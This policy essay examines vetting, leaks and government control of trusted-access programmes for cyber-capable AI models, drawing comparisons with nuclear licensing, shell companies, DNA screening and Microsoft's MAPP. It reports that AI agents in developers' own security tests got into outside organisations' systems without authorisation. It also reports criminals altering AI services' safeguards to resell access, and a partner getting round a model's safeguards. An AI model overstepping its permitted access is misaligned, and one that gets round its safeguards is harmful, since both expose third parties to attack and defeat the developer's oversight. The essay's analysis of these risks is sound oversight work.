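In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone in this group had leaked them on a public forum. Members of today's programmes use the models remotely and never receive the weights, so they cannot leak them in the same way. A thief would have to break into the developer or its cloud provider.

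### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October its developers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites.

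The damage seems to have been small at first. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no widespread exploitation.

No known report ties these flaws, or the leak, to a member of a trusted-access programme, but members' findings could leak in the same way. An attacker who learns roughly where a flaw is has much less code to search, and a public or open-weight model may be good enough to find it. Vetting the person who finds a flaw gives limited protection, because maintainers, testers and distributors also have to know about it before users receive the patch.

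The source of a leak may also be impossible to identify. When several parties report the same flaw, as happened with PHP this autumn, any of them or anyone they told could have started a rumour. The amount of sensitive information is growing too. By early November, Anthropic had sent open-source maintainers more than 4,400 reports for which it had no confirmed patch. Some will turn out to be mistaken, but the rest describe vulnerabilities in software that people are using now.

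### Impostors, resale and misuse by members

There is no widely reported case of a verified member misusing Anthropic's or OpenAI's programme, or of either company removing a member for misuse. The closest public incident is the fault in OpenAI's verification process that led it to remove some individual Blue accounts. The fault could have let an impostor in, but OpenAI did not say whether any of the people removed had been ineligible.

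Criminals and hostile states have misused AI models without joining a trusted-access programme. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The attacks came months before the first trusted-access pilot, so the hackers used a publicly available product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

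The clearest example of resale also comes from outside these programmes. In 2025, Microsoft described a group it called Storm-2139, which had collected exposed customer logins for AI services. The group altered what the services would do and sold access, along with instructions for producing harmful content. A criminal who stole a Daybreak Red account could similarly sell access to a model that refuses far less. It is unclear whether anyone has done this, or whether an approved firm has quietly let its customers use a restricted model directly.

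Harm can occur even when the user is honest. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents in their own security tests had got into outside organisations' systems (Fortune, 2026).

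### Why few reports are weak evidence of few incidents

The public learned of the main cases because someone chose to reveal them. The Discord group gave a journalist a demonstration, Cathedral wrote up its own test, and Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. A spy with access to Mythos Preview would have kept it secret, so the publicly known cases may not include espionage.

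Even a developer with complete records can overlook an incident for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. It had managed to contact two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

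Misuse by a member would often be harder to find, because a criminal's requests for exploits may look just like a penetration tester's. Under Anthropic's planned customer-storage system, alerts will go only to the customer, so even an honest company might dismiss the employee responsible without telling anyone else.

The victim of an attack, such as a hospital, may discover that someone exploited a flaw in its network, but its records won't normally show which model wrote the exploit, or whether the attacker used a vetted account, a public account or an open-weight model. Investigators would usually need the developer's records as well to connect the attack to a trusted-access programme.

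Developers learn about some misuse from others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. But the developer decides what to publish, and it has reasons to withhold cases, such as customers' confidentiality, a continuing investigation or embarrassment about its own vetting. The published cases are not a representative sample. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

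A lack of public reports proves little about how often members misuse these models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone notices 30% of misuse by members, investigators trace 30% of the noticed cases to a vetted account, and the developer publishes 30% of the traced cases. The public would then learn of 2.7% of incidents (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The next table gives the chance that the public learns of none.

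| Actual incidents | Chance of no public report |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 100 | 6% |

Someone who initially thought 2 incidents and 20 incidents equally likely, and then heard of none, should raise the probability of 2 only from 50% to about 62%. Hearing of none is stronger evidence against 100 incidents, and it would also be far stronger evidence if reporting were better. If half of all incidents became public, the chance of hearing of none after 20 had occurred would be about one in a million.

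Anthropic and OpenAI could make the record more informative without naming anyone by regularly publishing how many accounts each tier contains, how many they investigated and suspended, and how often they confirmed misuse, theft or resale. They would also need to publish the share of accounts whose conversations they can't read, because a low count of confirmed misuse means much less if that share is large.

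## What older controlled-access schemes show

The public can't tell how many impostors have got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks. Older schemes for controlling dangerous materials, tools and secrets have left a fuller record, partly because investigators have tested some of them covertly by applying under false names. The investigators know that all their applications are false, so they can count exactly how many the checks miss. But they can't tell from these tests how many real criminals apply, or what those criminals do once they have access.

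### Sham companies and radioactive material

Many American construction companies use moisture gauges that contain small amounts of radioactive material. To buy one, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over the commission's licensing powers. Someone who collected enough gauges could use their contents in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material to cause panic and an expensive clean-up.

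*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO team registered two companies that existed only on paper, then applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for one licence and to a state for another. An NRC examiner telephoned to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the gauges to the company's office between jobs. The company had no office, but the team faxed the promise anyway and received the licence about four weeks after applying. The NRC had given its examiners 12 checks to consider, such as looking the company up online, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them.

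The state stopped the other application without suspecting anything. Its examiner said she would visit the company before granting a licence, as the state did for all new licences, and the team withdrew because it had no premises to show her.

The team then altered the NRC licence to remove the limit on quantity and faxed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many gauges as the team had asked for, at a discount. A representative of one supplier said the company did not check customers' licences with the NRC. The two orders together would have reached category 3, the middle of five danger levels. Material at that level can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours.

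The NRC suspended licensing while it decided what to change. It disputed the danger, comparing the radiation from such a bomb to that of a CAT scan, but announced that it would now visit every new applicant or require them to come in person (NRC, 2007).

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second round, in which the team rented premises for three sham companies but left them empty. Officials visited all three. Two of the visits ended the applications, but at the third the official accepted the team's assurances without examining important parts of the business. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, pointed out that GAO had succeeded only once in three attempts. However, three attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, since one success is consistent with the screening failing anywhere from about 1% to 91% of the time.

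For its next test, GAO forged licences instead of applying for them. According to the NRC, the team set up five shell companies with websites and made the counterfeits from images it found on the internet. Two US vendors accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 material, which GAO refused on delivery and which was returned safely.

| GAO report | How the team tried | What stopped it | What it obtained |
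|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two companies on paper | One planned visit | One licence, and offers from two suppliers who saw an altered copy |
| 2016 | Three companies with empty premises | Two visits | One licence, and commitments for about double the licensed amount after altering it |
| 2022 | Shell companies with forged licences | Nothing, at two US vendors | Two shipments |

The commission mainly improved the step that GAO had got past first. In 2019 it updated its guidance to clarify which applicants count as unknown, and it required officials to visit all of them and ask about security. A draft rule that would have gone further failed when the commissioners tied 2–2. GAO had also recommended that sellers confirm every category 3 licence with a regulator, but the NRC still did not require this in 2024. By then, GAO counted 11 of its 18 recommendations to the NRC since 2012 as not implemented.

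A hosted AI model avoids the problem of forged licences. Anthropic and OpenAI approve members and supply the model themselves, so their systems can check each request against their own membership lists. Altering an approval email gains nothing, and a member can't secretly raise the number of permitted users.

Applicants can forge a redacted test report or a client reference as easily as a faxed licence, so this evidence has value only if the developer confirms it with the client or the body that issued it. Visits to the premises were the most effective check in GAO's tests, but the admission steps that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not include them, and applicants can complete those steps remotely. Visiting thousands of applicants would be expensive, and a small testing firm may have no office. A video interview in which the head of a red team explains a recent job would be cheaper, though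 a skilled impostor could pass it.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

OpenAI modelled its admissions process on know-your-customer checks, which have been part of banking and company formation for decades. International rules require firms that set up companies for others to identify the real owner, so that police can trace a company used for bribery or money laundering. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether those firms comply.

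The researchers sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company set up confidentially. They chose at random which version each firm received. In the ordinary version, the customer came from a small, wealthy country with little corruption. In another, the customer worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption. In a third, the customer came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the law, its penalties or an extra payment. Because of the random assignment, differences between the groups' replies show the effect of the wording and not of the kind of firm.

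In half of the replies, firms did not ask for certified photo identification, and in half of those they asked for no photo identification at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in wealthy countries.

Firms did not reliably apply stricter checks to riskier customers. Fewer firms replied to the customer from the corrupt country, but fewer asked for proper identification too. Findley and his co-authors suspect that careful firms ignored the email while careless ones carried on. The terrorism version of the email reduced both the number of firms that broke the rules and the number that followed them. An extra payment made firms less likely to comply. In one of the few encouraging results, mentioning the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, made firms less likely to offer a company without asking for identification.

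*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of approaches in 2020–21, after a decade of stricter rules. The table gives the percentage of approaches with each outcome.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
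| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

On average, a customer had to approach 11 firms in the first round and 10 in the second to find one that would sell an untraceable company. The rounds used different lists of firms, so the small decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

In 2010, firms tended to comply more in places with stricter laws, and differences in the laws accounted for about a sixth of the variation in compliance between places. The United States was the worst exception among the major centres. Most emails to American firms went unanswered, but of the 660 replies, 274 offered a company without asking for identification.

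During the decade, governments mainly responded by creating public registers of companies' owners. Nobody had to prove what they entered in the British register, and one owner was listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules, complained in 2019 that checks too often became "a tick-box process".

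AI developers have an advantage over this market because there are few of them. If each firm has a 10% chance of asking no questions, a criminal who writes to 20 firms has an 88% chance of finding one that will help. If three AI developers each had a 10% chance of making the same mistake, the criminal's chance would be 27%. The advantage shrinks if a criminal can apply repeatedly under different names, and it disappears once an open-weight model is good enough for the job. Developers can also close an account after admitting the wrong person, whereas a criminal with an untraceable company can move the money before anyone looks for the owner.

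A customer who shows a passport may still be a front for someone else. In 2009, Thai forces seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. The sole director of the company that had hired the plane was a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies had paid her fifteen dollars for each set of documents she signed, and she seems to have known nothing about the weapons. She would have passed a document check and a selfie check because her identity was real. A front could also hand a hardware key to the actual user. To catch such an applicant, a developer has to ask whether the person could plausibly do the work, or notice afterwards that somebody else is doing it.

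### Disguised DNA orders

Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. US law controls the complete genetic material of certain dangerous viruses and toxins, but not the shorter pieces that a skilled person could assemble into it. Suppliers screen orders for these pieces voluntarily, and government guidance advises them to confirm a customer's need with the customer's biosafety officer.

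Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested screening at 38 suppliers, with the knowledge of law enforcement. They ordered disguised but legal pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin. The disguise was imperfect by design, so that a supplier following the government's guidance would recognise the pieces. They ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office of an organisation without a laboratory as the delivery address.

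Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped, and only one of those asked for third-party evidence that the customer had permission. It asked because it had detected the ricin, and it sent its influenza pieces without comment.

Several of the 36 suppliers told Edison and his co-authors that they had detected the controlled sequences. These suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. They said they had shipped because each piece was legal and harmless by itself, and because customers would go to a less careful competitor if such orders were delayed. No supplier could see what the customer had bought elsewhere. The test therefore measured a voluntary system under commercial pressure, and it can't separate poor screening from a decision to sell.

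That defence is weaker for the follow-up. The team sent undisguised orders to eight American firms outside the consortium. By then, law enforcement had expected to have spoken to every supplier. All eight firms shipped the orders, and none checked who the customer was.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how a reporter for *The Guardian* exposed the same weakness in 2006 by inventing a company and having a short piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. It then planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in April 2025, but an executive order in May withdrew the plan for revision.

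The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening tools by trying to get past them, instead of relying on the suppliers' own statements. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover buyers without federal money, though two bills in Congress could extend it to them.

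That gap matters because a criminal needs only a few willing suppliers. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully, provided criminals couldn't tell which ones did. France provides some evidence that binding law helps. After suppliers learned in 2024 that French law covered longer pieces of DNA, more of those serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier turned down a free one.

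A strict AI developer may lose a penetration-testing firm to a less strict competitor, as a strict DNA supplier loses a laboratory. A criminal can also split the work, asking one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the exploit. A developer can connect requests from one account if it keeps the logs, but like a DNA supplier, it can't see what the customer requests elsewhere. Developers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, though that would mean telling competitors about their customers.

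Covert tests would also work for trusted-access programmes, and false applications would provide part of the measurement that Lbath and colleagues found missing. If testers sent 60 applications and the developer approved none, the true approval rate for similar impostors would probably be below 5%. The result would apply only to impostors as skilled as the testers, whereas a foreign intelligence service can spend years building a company's history. The developer would also have to keep the timing of the test from its reviewers.

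### Early warnings about Microsoft's flaws

The closest precedent for sharing vulnerability findings is Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the patches, so they can protect customers who haven't yet installed them. An attacker would also want nearly everything that members received. iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code* lists a full explanation of the flaw, a way to trigger it, advice on detecting attacks, and a file that demonstrates the problem.

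The programme helped defenders respond faster. Microsoft (2009) reported that the programme had 47 members by July 2009. One of them, the security firm Sourcefire, had previously needed about eight hours to work out a flaw from the patch and build a detection rule, and it now needed two. The time saved could let a member protect its customers before most attackers had finished the same analysis.

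In March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, it learned of public code that could crash unpatched computers but not take them over. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that details of the code seemed to match what it had given members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

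Part of the evidence was a packet of data written by Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw. He had sent it to the Zero Day Initiative, a scheme that passes researchers' discoveries to vendors. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the same packet appeared in the code on a Chinese website. The packet was unique, so whoever published the code must have had access to the confidential report. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that the company had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, from the programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

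Suspicions of leaks continued after Microsoft expelled one member. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server. A worldwide hacking campaign followed, which Microsoft blamed on a Chinese espionage group. In July 2025, hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Several security experts suspected a leak from MAPP, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. The public evidence for these later leaks is weaker than in 2012, when the packet tied the code to the confidential report.

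That month Microsoft stopped giving some members code that demonstrates a flaw and began giving them a general written description instead (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). The change applies to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

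Microsoft's new rule is based on a member's legal position, so even an honest company can't avoid it by passing vetting. Its country's law may require it to pass on what it learns, a concern that is also among Anthropic's grounds for refusal. Providing written descriptions without code also resembles the lower access tiers, which help users understand a flaw but not exploit it. Withholding the code protects less than it would have in 2012, since current models can often turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

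An AI developer can cut off a model that it hosts, but, like Microsoft, it cannot take back what a member has learned about a flaw. The thousands of unpatched findings from Glasswing are secrets of this kind, shared among testers, maintainers and the developer's own reviewers. Auriemma's packet suggests that a developer could put a harmless, unique detail in each recipient's copy of a report, such as an unusual variable name in the test code. This would help to trace a leak, but a careful leaker could rewrite the code first.

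### Pirated copies of an attack tool

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for red teams. It gives testers remote control of computers inside a client's network so they can imitate how an intruder moves from one machine to the next. Its owner, the US company Fortra, checks buyers before selling to them. Criminals got the program anyway, mostly by sharing copies with the licence check removed, and ransomware gangs have used such copies for years.

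A pirated copy runs on the criminal's own computer, so Fortra cannot switch it off or see who is being attacked with it. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare organisations obtained a US court order allowing them to disrupt servers that criminals used to control pirated copies. The next year, police in several countries had internet providers take down hundreds more. Criminals lost time and infrastructure, but anyone who still had a copy could rent another server.

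Fortra's checks probably kept many criminals from buying a licence, but they could not stop someone who already had a copy from using it. Members of a trusted-access programme never receive a copy of the model, so an AI developer would face the same problem only if someone stole the weights.

The model's output has no such protection. If a red team uses GPT-5.6-Cyber to build a reusable attack tool, the team can copy, lose or sell it like any other software. The tool might even be harder to detect than Cobalt Strike. Security companies have studied Cobalt Strike for years, but they may have no detection rules for a tool that a model recently wrote for one customer.

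### Vetted people who turned

Better checks on applicants would have done little to prevent some of the most serious betrayals, because the people responsible had genuine identities, skills and jobs. The cases below are known because investigators pursued them, so they don't show how often vetted professionals misuse their access.

The US Select Agent Program controls pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Edison and colleagues write that institutions holding them must register, prove that their facilities and safety procedures are adequate, screen their staff and keep strict inventories. The screening includes an FBI check of each person's record. Congress required this check in 2002, after anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators the previous autumn killed five people.

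The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped with the investigation. The scientist died in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the laboratory science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

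If the FBI was right, the scientist would have satisfied an AI developer on identity, competence and authority, with no obvious record of misconduct. A panel later examined the scientist's medical records and judged that they contained grounds for refusing access, which the Army had failed to follow up. An employer might learn of such warning signs, but a software company reviewing an online application almost certainly would not. This is a reason to rely on employers' checks for the higher tiers, as Anthropic does, although in this case the employer missed the signs.

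Inventories also work poorly for bacteria, because a scientist can take a tiny sample and grow more without visibly reducing the amount in the freezer. A developer that hosts a model has a better record, because every request passes through its servers. But an exploit that the model has already delivered poses the same problem as the bacteria, because someone can copy it and leave the original in place.

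Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Its former general manager pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components over about three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency.

Suppose Trenchant's staff had written those exploits with a permissive model. The developer's logs would have shown an exploit company requesting exploits, as the developer had approved. The executive committed the crime later by copying the exploits and selling them, which no classifier on the model could have detected. Trenchant's own controls on who could copy files, and to where, were a better way to prevent the theft. Alerting Trenchant might not have helped either, because the executive reportedly supervised its internal inquiry into a leak.

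Someone who uses the model itself to attack others leaves more evidence for the developer to find. In autumn 2025, people whose job was to help ransomware victims were charged by US prosecutors with carrying out ransomware attacks themselves. One had managed incident response at a security firm, and another had negotiated with extortionists on behalf of victims. Both pleaded guilty that December. They knew things that ordinary criminals don't, including how companies investigate attacks and how ransom negotiations usually go.

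They used ransomware supplied by an established criminal group and did not need an AI developer's approval, so removing them from a trusted-access programme would not by itself have stopped them. But if they had used a hosted model to break in, their requests would probably have named or described the victim's systems. The developer could then have closed their accounts during the attack if it had known that the victim was not a client.

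Anthropic and OpenAI don't see a testing firm's contracts, so they normally don't know which systems it has been hired to test. They could ask firms to register the systems each job covers and treat requests about any others as a reason to investigate. A dishonest firm could still register a victim as a client, but the false entry would leave a dated record under the firm's name, and the developer could check a sample of entries by asking the supposed clients.

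## Who decides and who is accountable

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules of their own programmes, judge the applications and decide how much to publish. The table shows who makes each decision and who outside the company has a say in it under the published rules.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The developer | The US government, for Anthropic's highest tier |
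| A second look after a refusal | The same developer: Anthropic on a new application after seven days, OpenAI only if its system offers another attempt | No one |
| Removal of a member | The developer, which in Anthropic's case has sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies | No one, though the US government can restrict a whole model |
| Publication of results | The developer, for its own scans, tests and totals | Software vendors, for flaws in their own products |
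| Response to misuse | The developer, often after the customer's staff have investigated | Police and prosecutors, if they learn of a crime |

### Refusals and removals

Neither company's published rules offer an appeal to someone outside the company or describe an outside audit of admissions. The companies also do not appear to have published how many applicants they refuse or how many members they remove.

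If Anthropic turns down a firm because of the firm's clients or its country's laws, reapplying is little use, because Anthropic will be judging the same facts.

Applicants have reported different treatment from OpenAI's support staff. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user whom Anthropic had verified failed OpenAI's verification, and support could neither explain the failure nor pass the case on. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user received a welcome email for Daybreak Blue and lost access a day later, and support passed the case to a specialist. Nobody has confirmed either report, and the second user may have lost access because of the verification fault that OpenAI disclosed. Neither user could tell whether OpenAI suspected them of something or its software had failed.

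Developers have reason to withhold detailed explanations, which show impostors what to change, and to avoid hearings before removal, which would give criminals time to finish an attack. But a developer could suspend an account at once and let an outsider review the decision afterwards. Such a review would matter most to a penetration-testing firm, which could lose a client if it lost access to the model halfway through a job.

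Outsiders also have little independent information about the models. The US government tests some of them at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models.

### CISA and the NSA

The US government's cyberdefence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was not among the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. CISA advises banks, hospitals and utilities on which threats to deal with first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that more than 40 companies and organisations had the model but CISA did not. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency got full access around 10 June, about nine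 weeks after the launch, but still had no clear guidance from the White House on using it.

It is unclear who was responsible for the delay. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and White House officials were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. Meanwhile, organisations that rely on CISA for advice were getting it from an agency that could not try the model itself.

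The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and defends military networks, already had Mythos Preview in April, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, later told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside government systems, or receiving a model for security tests. A developer can monitor the first arrangement much more easily than the second.

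According to the same report, the NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A spy agency sometimes benefits when a flaw stays unfixed, which conflicts with Glasswing's purpose of fixing flaws. This conflict matters more now that the NSA helps to decide how developers release their models.

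### The executive order

President Trump gave the NSA that role on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up the following process:

1. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
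3. The developer and the government may together select the trusted partners that receive early access.

Developers can decline the last two steps but not the first. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the test the NSA uses to make its decision (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the order, officials decide when to share an assessment with the developer.

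The order also told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches. If the clearinghouse works, it could reduce the duplicate reports maintainers now receive.

An organisation that officials leave out has no remedy under the order, which creates no right enforceable in court. It also can't read the detailed rules, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article of 13 October (Conner, 2026), lists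 points that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but it does not name the agency, give the government's criteria or explain whether officials can veto an applicant. A refused company may not know whether Anthropic or the government objected.

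### Nineteen days without the models

Ten days after the order, the government showed how much power it had over access. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

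The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely used export controls. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first consulting the public. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

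How far the law reaches depends on what counts as the export:

- The model's weights fit the law best, but customers who use a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Banning all foreign use on this ground would require the government to show that Anthropic's safeguards do not stop such answers.
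- Remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to it, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a member of Glasswing. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not check either account because nobody had published the method.

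On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). About 100 American organisations reportedly regained it first (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Earlier that month, about 200 firms, some based abroad, had access to a Mythos model through Glasswing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 and the remaining access to Mythos 5.

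Anthropic's vetting did not protect members from the order. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. A similar order could cause the same disruption today, because Anthropic checks the passport or identity card of the person who applies on an organisation's behalf, but not of everyone there who uses the model. A member that depends on one developer's model for urgent security work needs a substitute ready.

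### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner's Lawfare article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument Conner had set out in full in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step creates a licence, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and has twice decided when the public could have one. The threat of export controls gives developers a strong reason to agree to "voluntary" requests.

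On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI added that such requests should not be the "long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the wider release.

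Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. Wingrove and Metz write that the government approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that their "participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI still controlled admission if officials only received a list, but if officials could remove names from it, they were deciding which companies could use the model to defend themselves.

The text of the order supports the contrary case, because it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) emphasises this point and presents the framework as an early look at possible security risks. According to Lawfare, the administration also cut the government's access period from 90 days in a draft to 30. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three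 weeks and followed a specific security complaint. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The order's disclaimer is narrower than its supporters suggest. It establishes that this part of the order creates no licensing power, but the Commerce Department could still use existing export laws, and it did so ten days later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the order rules out licensing while creating a government test for dangerous models, which a licensing system would need.

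"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but it is harder to know whether it describes the system now. The best evidence against it would be a developer that refused to take part, released a covered model and suffered no penalty, but Kosiba would not name the companies involved. According to Defense One, the programme also excludes open-weight models, so the government's early review doesn't apply to the models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

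In trusted-access programmes, secret selection may be a greater problem than delay. Conner imagines an administration that lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other, or that favours a company in which the president's family has invested. If the selection rules were unpublished, those left out might never find out.

### Access outside the United States

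Foreign organisations can join these programmes. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries, and its current rules do not reserve any tier for Americans. Some foreign governments have had deeper access for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examined OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Foreign members depend on US government decisions. If ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, or a NATO cyber team applied for Specialized Access, US officials would help judge the application. If it were admitted, an order like the one in June could still cut off its staff because of their nationality, even if they had followed the rules.

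*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the June events as part of a wider shift that moves decisions about who may use these models out of open politics. US allies have the further problem that their voters have no say over the officials who decide.

The US government can reply that a model capable of breaking into American systems can legitimately be put under export controls, and that foreign users still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes its products. The second point applies to widely used software, but not to a tax system or hospital records program used in only one country. The maker of such software needs either direct access to the model or a supplier that has access.

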